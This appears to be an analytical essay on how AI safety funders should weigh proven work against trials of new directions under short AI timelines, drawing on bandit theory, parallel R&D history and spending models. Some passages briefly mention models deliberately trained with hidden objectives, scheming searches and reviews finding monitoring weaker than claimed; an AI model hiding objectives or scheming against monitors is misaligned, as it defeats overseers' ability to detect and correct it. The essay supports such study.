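Researchers also train models to misbehave on purpose, to check whether safety methods would catch the problem. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the case for such test models in August 2023. In March 2025, Anthropic reported an exercise in which teams of researchers had to discover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. By August 2026 the approach was part of the company's formal safety argument, though the claim it supported was modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", apparently meaning test models of this kind, makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

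Policy ideas can spread about as fast. In September 2023, METR's forerunner and Anthropic set out the idea of a "responsible scaling policy", in which a developer commits to certain safeguards before moving on to more capable models. Two years later, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks of roughly this kind. Quick adoption doesn't guarantee that the content survives. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange in which Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company included that the third version of its policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

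The delays for the four research directions therefore ran from about one year to more than four and a half. If a funder had two annual rounds left, only the evaluations and the first exercise with misaligned models would have arrived in time. With four rounds left, everything except human feedback would have arrived, though sparse autoencoders would have been in use for little more than a year. The second premise is plausible if someone expects the deadline at the end of 2028, but looks false if they expect it at the end of 2034.

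A list of successes makes research look faster than it usually is. Suppose ten directions started in late 2022, and one reached developers after one year, another after two, and so on up to ten. A list made in late 2026 would include only the first four, whose average delay is 2.5 years, while the average for all ten is 5.5. Directions that never reach developers have no delay to count. In May 2018, "AI safety via debate" proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Nearly seven years later, Hobbhahn was still suggesting that somebody try its techniques in settings designed to resemble real sabotage.

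Deliberately misaligned test models and training from human feedback were also developed largely inside the companies that used them. An outside grantee has to hire people, then persuade a developer to adopt the result. AI assistance may now be shortening some of these delays, but the AI progress that makes this possible also leaves less time for safety work.

### What counts as proven

The third premise is that some existing work reduces risk and that more money would buy more of it at about the same value. Developers' use of a method is weak evidence that it reduces risk. They had commercial reasons to adopt human feedback, which makes models more useful to customers. They can also run evaluations for years without reducing any risk if nobody acts on the results.

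METR's most relevant test of that claim is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026), which assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

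The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, although they say that none of their conclusions changed during its review. Anthropic's own argument also relies partly on the models' limits. The company first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it rates catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters meant to catch chemical and biological misuse.

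This is a reason to doubt that the proven payoff will stay at 0.5 per round. If the main protection so far has been that models could not do much harm, existing safety work built its record in years when it was hardly needed. Its payoff could fall as capabilities grow, and if timelines are short, that growth will come within the few rounds left. If the funder expects the proven payoff to average 0.25 instead of 0.5 over three remaining rounds, the threshold for trying a new direction drops from 25% to 10%.

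Defenders of existing work reasonably reply that a modest, measured reduction in risk is better evidenced than an untried idea. Researchers can count how many deliberately misaligned models an audit catches, and improve the audit when it misses some. The October review came out of the evaluation work that funders would be scaling up, and it gave outsiders a specific warning they could act on this year. Researchers proposing a new direction can't offer anything comparable when they apply for their first grant.

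New directions would also have to work on more capable models. If growing capabilities halve the value of old and new approaches alike, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the threshold. METR's findings favour exploration only if new approaches are more likely than existing ones to keep working as models improve. People who disagree about that usually disagree about the nature of the problem. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can probably succeed if safety mainly requires operational excellence and people who care about it, but that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that. On the first view, funders should spend most of their money on better monitoring and more thorough audits. On the second, those methods may stop working when they are needed, so an untested idea with a 10% chance of continuing to work could be the better grant.

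Many funders may follow the same argument at once, which would make it harder for proven work to absorb the extra money well. On the logarithmic rule, if a field has already spent $100 million and funders add another $100 million, the last new dollar does half as much good as the first. A proven payoff of 0.5 would again fall to 0.25, with the same effect on the threshold. A small funder can ignore its own effect on a field of that size, but it should pay attention to what large funders are doing.

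The work may also not be short of money. Hobbhahn wanted somebody to search 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming, which he thought would take little effort, but only a developer has the data. He also wanted every developer to have a full team building monitors, which an outside grant can't create. Access is improving, at least at Anthropic. The company shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks after the October review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR would probably have learned much less with a larger budget but without that access.

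## Payoffs that count only at the end, and trials run side by side

So far, the funder has lost a round of the proven payoff with every failed trial, because the fifth premise is that good done in each round adds up. Suppose instead that all that matters is which safety method AI developers have available at the deadline. The funder then has a final payoff, an objective that counts only the situation at the deadline.

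When payoffs count only at the end, a funder in the two-direction example loses nothing by trying the new direction before the last round, because the funder can return to the proven direction if the trial fails. With two rounds left, any chance of success above zero justifies a trial, whereas the chance must exceed 33% when payoffs add up across rounds. The threshold rises to 50% only in the last round.

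A short horizon still hurts such a funder because it allows fewer attempts. Suppose there are many untried directions, each with a 30% chance of working. Ten rounds allow nine trials and a 96% chance that at least one succeeds, while three rounds allow two trials and a 51% chance. But if nothing has worked yet, the funder should keep trying new directions until the last round.

Bandit theorists describe the two objectives in terms of regret, or how far a choice falls short of the best option. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, consider a chooser who samples several options for n rounds and then recommends one. Simple regret is the average payoff of the best option minus that of the recommended one. Cumulative regret is the total shortfall over the n rounds of sampling. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, cumulative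 regret matters because every patient given the worse treatment suffers. A cosmetics company testing face creams cares about simple regret because only the cream it later sells will earn money.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that keeping cumulative regret low conflicts with keeping simple regret low. To keep cumulative regret low, a chooser must rarely sample options that look poor, which makes it more likely to remain mistaken about one that is better than it looks. Simple regret then falls at best as a power of n, the number of rounds, so each halving takes more rounds than the last. If the chooser instead divides the rounds evenly among the options, simple regret falls exponentially, and each halving takes about the same number of rounds. But the proof concerns large n. For small or moderate n, they found that strategies designed for low cumulative regret can do better than even division,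 so the theorem doesn't imply that a funder with five rounds should spread its money evenly.

A compromise called Successive Rejects drops the weakest option at the end of each phase. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), it performs close to the best possible, and the difficulty of the problem is the sum of 1/gap² over the inferior options, where the gap is how much worse an option is than the best. An option that is worse by 0.5 adds 4 to the difficulty, and one worse by 0.1 adds 100. Most of the testing therefore goes into separating nearly equal options, where a mistake does the least harm, so a funder in a hurry can leave those comparisons unsettled.

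### Whether safety work adds up

Much safety work accumulates. Researchers keep their skills, developers can go on using a monitoring tool, and a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. The clearest candidate for a payoff that counts only at the end is the choice of how to train the first AI system that will take over safety research. If a developer makes that choice only once, the second-best method may contribute nothing.

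A funder who cares only about the deadline can still lose progress by running a trial. Suppose each round of proven work adds 0.5 to a stock of preparedness, and only the size of the stock at the deadline matters. A failed trial leaves the stock 0.5 smaller than it would have been, so the thresholds are the same as for payoffs that add up. A failed trial loses nothing only if another round of funding would not have improved the proven method by the deadline. That seems unlikely for monitoring or audits, where another year of work would probably catch more misbehaviour.

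Developers also train new models repeatedly and can use several methods on the same model, so most of what funders pay for looks closer to the cumulative case. The main exception is the choice of training method. If half of the value depends on the method in use at the deadline and half accumulates round by round, a failed trial loses half as much value, while a success is worth as much as before. With three rounds left, the threshold falls from 25% to 14%. The fifth premise is roughly right for most grants, but a funder who applies it to everything will explore too little.

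### Twenty trials at once

Large funders can also explore more before a deadline by trying many things in the same round. Suppose a funder has 20 units of money per round. Each new direction has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, and a trial costs one unit. As in the two-direction example, the payoff per unit is 0.5 for proven work, 1 for a new direction that works and 0 for one that doesn't. The funder runs one set of trials in the first round, and any direction that works can absorb the whole budget from then on.

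Without trials, the funder gets 10 units of good per round. Each trial gives up 0.5 and returns 0.05 on average, a loss of 0.45. With k trials, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^k, and a winner raises the payoff from 10 to 20 in each of the n − 1 later rounds. The expected gain is

10(n − 1)(1 − 0.95^k) − 0.45k.

An additional trial matters only if all the others fail, so each one adds less than the one before. With three rounds left, the sixteenth trial adds 0.463 to the expected later payoff, just above its cost of 0.45, and the seventeenth would add 0.440. With two rounds left, the third trial adds 0.451 and the fourth would add 0.429.

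| Rounds left | Best number of trials | Chance that at least one works | Payoff without trials | Expected gain from trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 64% | 100 | 48.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 56% | 30 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 14% | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 |

With ten rounds left, the funder would run 45 trials if it could afford them. Even with three rounds left, it should spend 80% of the first round's budget on ideas that will each probably fail.

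A funder with one unit per round and the same three rounds left should try none of them. With a trial, it would give up 0.45 in the first round for a 5% chance of gaining 0.5 in each of the other two, an expected gain of 0.05. The large funder gives up the same amount per trial, but a success improves the use of 40 units of later money instead of two. In this example, a single trial is worthwhile when the later money is at least 18 times the money spent on the trial (0.45 divided by 0.05 × 0.5). The small funder would need 19 rounds to reach that ratio.

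Funders deciding how much to explore should therefore consider how many trials they can run at once and how much money could later go to the ones that succeed, as well as how many years they have left. A foundation that loses half its remaining grant rounds while its annual budget grows fivefold may have more reason to explore than before.

Small funders can sometimes include other funders' later grants when they work out what a trial is worth. If twenty funders with one unit each considered only their own later grants, they would all reject the trials, although together they should run sixteen. A donor who can persuade larger funders to act on a result has a case for paying for the trial, provided those funders would not have paid for it themselves.

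The least realistic assumption is that one winner can use the whole budget well. A group that received one unit this year can rarely spend twenty well next year, because it has to hire and train people first. The next table shows the best number of trials when each winner can use only part of the budget and the rest goes to other winners or to proven work.

| Rounds left | Winner can absorb 20 units per round | 10 units | 5 units |
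|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With ten rounds left, the limits on what a winner can absorb don't change the number of trials. With three rounds left, halving what a winner can absorb cuts the expected gain from 4.0 to 0.4, and with a limit of five units no trial is worth running. If a winner could never absorb more than its original one unit, the large funder, like the small one, would need more than 19 rounds to gain anything. A funder should therefore check whether winners could grow quickly before running many trials near a deadline. They might, perhaps because an existing organisation could adopt the method.

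It also matters whether the trials are independent, because twenty directions that all rely on models' written reasoning staying honest could fail together. In the extreme case where all succeed or all fail, a funder learns as much from one trial as from sixteen, so the large funder with three rounds left should run just one.

The example also allows only one set of trials. If the funder can run a new set whenever the previous one fails, the expected gain with ten rounds left rises from 48.7 to 70.4. With three rounds left, it barely changes, from 4.00 to 4.03, because a winner found in the second round would have only one round left.

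### Rival approaches in practice

Economists worked on this problem during the Cold War, when the US Air Force had to decide how many competing weapon designs to fund. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the desired advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the full system. The last condition resembles the ratio of 18 in the funding example, because in both the first test has to be cheap relative to the spending it guides.

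Nelson's best-known example, from a 1961 article, is a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. A good design then needs another $50 million and 20 months, while any other design needs $100 million and 50 months. If several prototypes turn out well, the Air Force develops one of them. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworked the example and added the option of building prototypes one after another.

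| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because it makes an expensive design less likely. A third adds $2.8 million and saves 4.3 months, so it is worth building if a month is worth $1 million, as Nelson assumed. A fourth is worth building only if a month is worth more than about $2.2 million. Trying the designs one after another is cheapest, but takes 19 months longer than building three at once. A nearer deadline makes each month more valuable, and so favours building more prototypes at once.

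Running projects all at once to save time can be expensive when each is unlikely to succeed. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the aim is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest schedule over six periods starts with 6 projects, then adds 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in later periods as long as every earlier project has failed. This takes 60 projects in the worst case but only about 23 on average, because an early success ends the search. A developer in a hurry would start all 60 at once and pay for every one. Scherer also found that most of the saving comes from adding a second period, and that further periods save little more.

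The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a large-scale example of running trials side by side. In May 1942 its planners were considering four ways to produce the explosive material. Gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation would each extract a rare form of uranium, while a nuclear reactor would produce plutonium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the planners could not identify a front-runner, so they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. Scherer counts five approaches, with an expected cost of about $100 million each.

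Many Manhattan Project scientists at first thought the centrifuge was the most promising method. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* describes how its motors, shafts and bearings kept failing. The project cut it back to limited research in November 1942 and gave up on expanding it in January 1944. According to the Department of Energy's *Gaseous Diffusion*, builders started on the gaseous diffusion plant in June 1943, before anyone had found a suitable barrier, the plant's most important component. By the end of 1945, that plant had cost $512 million, the electromagnetic plant $478 million and the plutonium works at Hanford $390 million, out of a total of $1.89 billion, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

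The uranium plants were eventually run in series. A smaller thermal diffusion plant, which cost about $16 million, slightly enriched the uranium before it went to the gaseous diffusion plant and then to the electromagnetic one. No plant had reached the necessary enrichment alone, according to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant*. Planners who had expected to choose only one method would have missed this combination. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb plutonium. The abandoned centrifuge later became the preferred method of low-income nations, Scherer notes, so it was a good choice for a longer horizon, though a poor one for a three-year deadline.

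The project is famous partly because it succeeded, and it had advantages that safety funders lack. Its engineers could measure how enriched their uranium was, but safety researchers have no comparable measure of whether a method would still work against a much more capable AI, so twenty simultaneous trials might all be inconclusive.

A more recent crash programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six COVID-19 vaccine candidates for about $18 billion. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, reports that two completed their clinical trials in ten months, compared with the usual ten years or more for a vaccine, and four eventually won US approval. Forecasts put the pandemic's harm to the United States at $26 billion a day, so shortening it by a single day could justify the whole budget. The programme's chief operating officer told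 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that the plan had been to back two candidates on each of four vaccine technologies, which reduced the risk that all would fail for the same reason.

Four successes out of six suggest the vaccine candidates were not long shots. Fewer than 7% of vaccine candidates sponsored outside industry reach the market, and six independent candidates with a 7% chance each would have only a 35% chance of producing at least one success. D'Souza and colleagues give much of the credit to a decade of publicly funded research on coronaviruses and the technologies behind the vaccines. They think cancer research may still need to go step by step, because it is unclear whether any of several technologies could quickly produce a cure. For safety funders, the comparison is more encouraging about methods with years of basic research behind them than about ideas that still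 need it.

### How fast to spend

A funder with savings can also run more trials before the deadline by spending sooner. Two models of how quickly to spend produced very different results.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence accumulate, but they also decay, with influence losing half its value in less than three years. The funder tries to maximize the probability that AGI goes well, which depends on how much research and influence it has when AGI arrives, and success is judged only at that point.

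They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, when actual spending was at most 3%. The best spending rate reached about 35% if the median date for AGI was 2030 and the safety problem was hard. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best rate averaged about 30% over the rest of the decade with a 2030 median, and about 12% with a 2040 median.

In Michael Dickens's model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate is also higher when timelines are shorter, but it never exceeds 5% a year. It reaches 5% when the median date for AGI is ten years away. If the median date is around 2050, the rate peaks at about 3%.

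Timelines explain little of the gap, since the shortest timelines in the two models have similar medians, eight and ten years away. The most important difference is probably how the models treat leftover money. Dickens counts the good that a funder could do with its remaining capital after AGI arrives safely, whereas Cook and Corlouer give that money no value. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave it no value, and its best plan was to spend a much larger share of the budget each decade, in some cases all of it. A foundation that also funds global health has much more reason to keep money back than one that exists only to make AI safe.

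Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a funder can save now and catch up later. In Cook and Corlouer's model, doubling a year's research spending raises that year's progress by only 23%, which makes catching up expensive and favours an early start. They also assume that the funder's capital initially grows by 20% a year, so the funder can spend a fifth of it each year without shrinking it. They found that the best spending rate is lower when capital grows more slowly.

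Their higher figures depend on rough guesses. Cook said he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". In November 2022 he reran the model with uncertainty about nearly all its inputs, and the best fixed rate fell to 4–6% a year, close to Dickens's maximum. If the rate could change in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% afterwards.

A month later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much having the right timeline matters. A funder that went from near certainty in a median around 2039 to near certainty in 2027, and changed its spending to match, would improve its expected result by about 40%. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the shorter timeline made very little difference. Funders need not revise their budgets after every new forecast, but a change as large as the one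 many people have made since 2022 should affect those budgets. A funder that expects AGI by 2029 has less time than in any of these cases, which makes the higher rates more plausible for it.

Neither model separates new directions from proven ones, but the rate of spending affects how many trials make sense. Take a funder with 60 units of savings, three rounds left and the 5% directions from before. If it spends 20 units per round, it should run 16 trials, provided a successful direction can absorb the money. If it spends 5% of its savings a year, it has about three units per round, and a success would redirect only about six units of later spending. It should then run no trials, because a trial is worth running only if a success would redirect at least 18 units.

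But extra money, like the extra people in Ord's argument, does little to speed up research whose stages must be done in order. On Cook and Corlouer's assumptions, spending three years' research money in one year produces only 1.4 times the progress of an ordinary year. A team can't audit a test model before somebody has built it, and a developer can't adopt a method before seeing the results. Unless AI can do the research itself, some of these delays will remain however much a funder spends.

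Suppose each of the 5% directions needs money only in the first round, but takes three rounds to produce a result and is useful only afterwards. The funder with 20 units per round should run 20 trials with six rounds left, 14 with five and none with four. Doubling its budget would make 14 trials worthwhile with four rounds left. With three rounds left, no budget would make a trial worthwhile.

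## Not knowing how much time is left

The first premise, that few funding rounds remain, treats the deadline as known. Nobody knows it, and most people who expect transformative AI soon also give some chance to its taking much longer. In the two-direction example, this uncertainty is easy to include. The expected gain from an immediate trial is

p × n(1 − s) − (1 − p) × s.

Each extra round adds the same amount, p(1 − s), so a funder who is unsure of n can use the average number of rounds rather than the most likely number.

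Suppose the funder thinks 2 and 16 rounds are equally likely. The average is 9 rounds, so with a proven payoff of 0.5, a trial is worthwhile if the new direction has at least a 10% chance of working. If the funder were certain that only 2 rounds remained, the threshold would be 33%. Even if the funder thinks 2 rounds are 90% likely and 16 rounds are 10% likely, the average is 3.4 rounds and the threshold falls to 23%.

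Real forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and his median was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. Toby Ord divided the same forecast by American presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If funding rounds are annual from 2027, arrival in those four periods would leave roughly 1, 4, 8 and at least 10 rounds. Counting the last as exactly 10 gives an average of 5.1 rounds and a threshold of 16%. A funder who took 2028 as the deadline would expect only one round and set the threshold at 50%.

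Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast to argue for what he calls broad timelines. He thinks well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range of dates. The best-known forecasters on both sides also have wide distributions. Ord's own median was 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He was especially critical of officials who hear that experts are uncertain and then plan for whichever plausible date suits them.

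These forecasts predate the evidence of November, when Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Suppose a funder takes the top of that range as the chance that only the 2027 round counts, and expects ten useful rounds otherwise. The average number of useful rounds is then 4.15, and the threshold is 19%. To get back to a threshold of 33%, the funder would have to be 89% sure that 2027 was the last useful round. So premise 1 requires a low probability of a late deadline, and a 65% chance of an early one isn't enough.

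Funders shouldn't count all the late possibilities in full, though. A method that works in 2027 is unlikely to keep its advantage for decades, because somebody else would probably have discovered it by then, or a different kind of AI would have made it useless. A funder whose average depends on what happens after 2050 is therefore probably counting too many rounds. If the advantage lasts at most ten rounds, a funder who expects 2 or 16 should count the 16 as 10, which reduces the average to 6 and raises the threshold to 14%.

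### Waiting until the early deadline has passed

So far the funder has had to run the trial now or never. It could instead fund proven work for two rounds and try the new direction only if the early deadline hasn't arrived by then. There would then be 14 rounds left, and the trial would be worthwhile if its chance of success were above 7%.

The advantage of trying now over waiting is that a successful direction also gets used in the first two rounds, which adds p × 2 × 0.5 = p. The disadvantage is that if the deadline is early and the trial fails, the funder loses a round of proven work that waiting would have saved, which subtracts (1 − p) × 0.5 × 0.5. The gain and the loss are equal at p = 20%.

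| Chance that the new direction works | Expected gain from trying now | Expected gain from waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.25 | −0.06 | No trial |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 | Wait |
| 15% | 0.25 | 0.31 | Wait |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.88 | Try now |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.63 | Try now |

More generally, if the proven payoff is again 0.5 and the early deadline comes after e rounds with probability q, trying now is best only when p is at least q/(q + e). For the funder who is 90% sure of 2 rounds, this threshold is 31%, slightly below the 33% that applies when 2 rounds are certain. For the funder who gives 65% to a single round, it is 39%, twice the threshold without waiting.

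This restores much of the case for the first premise. When nothing is lost by delaying a trial, the funder should treat it this year almost as if the deadline were sure to be early. But the funder is only postponing the trial, and should fund it later if there is still time.

Berry and Fristedt's theorem that someone who has chosen the known option should stay with it doesn't apply to this calculation, because it requires a "regular" pattern of weights on the rounds. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) gives the condition. If b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on are the total weights from each round onwards, the square of each total from b₂ on must be at least the product of the totals on either side of it. For the funder with 2 or 16 rounds, the first two rounds have weight 1, and the other fourteen have weight 0.5 because the funder reaches them only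 half the time. The first four totals are therefore 9, 8, 7 and 6.5. The condition fails at the third total, because 7² is 49, which is less than 8 × 6.5 = 52.

The condition fails because the funder's prospects improve after the second round. Once the early deadline has passed, the funder can expect 14 more rounds, compared with 9 at the start. If every round had the same chance of being the last, its prospects would stay the same after each round and waiting would never help. With a one-in-five chance, for example, the average would be five rounds, and the funder should immediately start any trial with more than a 17% chance of success. Waiting therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks the danger is concentrated in the next few years and will then recede.

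Many forecasts have a peak followed by a long tail, but the peak tends to move. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their medians for fully automated coding by more than a year in one quarter, with Kokotajlo's going from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had earlier put his median for the automation of remote work at 2027, then moved it later. A funder who postpones trials until the short timelines have been ruled out could easily find, two years later, that the danger is again two years away. Each postponement loses 0.3 units for the direction with a 30% chance of working. The funder should decide in advance how it will judge that the early deadline has passed, or it may never run the trial.

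### Work that cannot wait

People often argue without mathematics for the same policy of doing the work that helps with short timelines now and leaving the rest for later, if time remains. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, calls this option value. People who prepare for an early deadline can change plans if it doesn't come, but they can't get the lost years back if they prepare for a late deadline and it comes early. Delaney notes that the main exception is work with many steps that have to happen in order.

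The exception matters for slow trials, such as the earlier example of a direction that needs one round's money and becomes useful after three. If either 2 or 16 rounds are left, the direction can't help in the 2-round case, so starting now beats waiting only if its chance of success is above 50%. Waiting is worthwhile once that chance reaches 9%. This is the best case for waiting, because plenty of time remains even after a two-round delay.

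If the late deadline comes after 6 rounds instead of 16, a funder who waits two rounds has four left and could use the trial's result in only one of them. In that case, postponing the trial is never worthwhile. Starting it now is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 67% and a success would be twice as good as the proven direction, or if the chance is above 17% and a success would be five times as good. Waiting does the most harm when the deadline is neither very near nor very far, because slow work can then finish in time only if it starts now.

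Similarly, if a research community grows by 20% a year, starting it two years late leaves it about 31% smaller at every later date. Ord's examples of work that takes years to produce results include founding a research field or an organisation, completing a doctorate, and rising through the ranks of a government. He estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to real influence. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, adds two examples: supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may later win senior ones, and building a safety research community in China. They doubt that people can put off all such work without loss.

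Ord gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. On that view, the risk of arriving too late removes only a fifth of a book's expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best about half the time after accounting for timelines, since people's best option is often several times better than the next. A funder who thinks transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving within five years should cut the book's value by four fifths, and very few projects are five times better than the alternative.

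A funder also can't always postpone a trial, because a team that gets no grant this year may have taken other jobs by the time the funder comes back.

### Weighing timelines by leverage

The averages so far have weighted each timeline only by its probability, but the same effort can do more good on some timelines than on others. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. A funder should weight each timeline by its probability multiplied by its leverage, because a timeline on which a grant would achieve nothing is no reason to make the grant, however likely that timeline is.

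Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave the first careful argument that work on early timelines has higher leverage. Only people already working can address a danger that comes soon, while many more will have the chance to work on one that comes late. If returns diminish, an extra year of work therefore does more good in the early case. He compared two problems, S for AI that arrives soon and L for AI that arrives later, using two models that he expected to err in opposite directions.

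The first counts only the direct value of the work. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work adds to the chance of success in proportion to 1/r, where r is the total work the problem will receive before somebody needs the solution. The value of work on the early problem relative to the later one is

p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S),

where p is the probability of facing each problem and n is how relevant today's work will be to it. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, and their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They thought early AI was much less likely, but that today's work would be somewhat more relevant to it and that it would get only a tenth of the total effort. The product is 3.3, so direct work on the early problem came out about three times as valuable.

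In the second model, work attracts more work. The total done on each problem grows exponentially, so someone who increases it by 1% today leaves it 1% larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. What matters is how large a percentage a unit of work adds, which depends on h, the amount done so far. The ratio becomes

p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

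The median estimate of the second term was 3, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On growth effects alone, work on the later problem was therefore about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

The individual estimates varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 if you multiply all the lowest answers and 153 if you multiply all the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither problem beats the other by several orders of magnitude and, more tentatively, that people should pay more attention to early AI. He suspected that they were neglecting it partly because people don't like to spend twenty years on something that will probably look foolish afterwards.

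By "soon" he meant within 20 years, and by "later" the five decades after that. Anything up to 2035 counted as soon, so the factor of three doesn't support preferring 2027 to 2035. We can still apply the formula to the present. Suppose the safety field has already done as much work as it would do in five more years at its current rate, and that the rate stays level. A deadline after 2 rounds then means a total of 7 years' work, and one after 16 rounds means a total of 21. If today's work is equally relevant to both deadlines, a unit of it has three times as much leverage with the earlier one.

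For the funder who thinks 2 and 16 rounds equally likely, that leverage gives the early world 75% of the weight and the late one 25%. The weighted average falls from 9 rounds to 5.5, and the threshold for an immediate trial rises from 10% to 15%. If the trial can wait, the threshold for running it now rises from 20% to 27%. These changes are noticeable, but a leverage of three is far too small to make the late world irrelevant.

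### Whether early worlds are worth more

MacAskill and Taylor think this reasoning overlooks that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, and that how good it would be may depend on when AI arrives. They therefore measure leverage as the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the expected value of the future without a takeover. They compared three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

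Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure in the century after AI arrives, such as a tiny group seizing control or a catastrophic war, and multiplied the results. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best achievable future, Taylor got 0.21 if AI arrives in 2027 and 0.27 if it arrives in 2035. MacAskill was much more pessimistic about people's values and got 0.044 and 0.068. The future is therefore worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario by Taylor's figures and 54% more by MacAskill's. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have higher leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce it there by more than about 1.3 points by Taylor's figures, or 1.5 by MacAskill's.

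Both of them estimated a worse outcome for the 2045 scenario than for 2035, mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then. (Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 in the note, so her gap between 2035 and 2045 should be about 75% instead of 93%.) One reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead. Both had expected that later would always be better, and they admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 best.

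A handicap of 29% or 54% is also small if the neglect of early worlds multiplies leverage by anything like three. Forethought advises experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start work immediately to focus on short timelines. It advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because when little time is left, people are scarcer than money, and it is hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before new projects have had time to grow. Funders' resources may also grow while they wait. At the 10–25% a year that MacAskill and Taylor report for the effective altruism community, they would be two to six times as large after eight years. A slower arrival might also leave a long period in which funders could pay for AI systems to do safety research.

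This would mean that a large funder should plan its exploration over a longer horizon than its grantees. It might reasonably act as if eight or nine rounds remained, while a researcher at an AI company acts as if two did. The argument is weaker for a funder with a million dollars, who doesn't need to find uses for billions and can probably hire somebody competent this year. It is also weaker now than in January. Someone who gives 65% to the 2027 scenario and 35% to the 2035 one considers the first 1.9 times as likely, which outweighs even MacAskill's 54% unless the money would achieve much less in the 2027 scenario.

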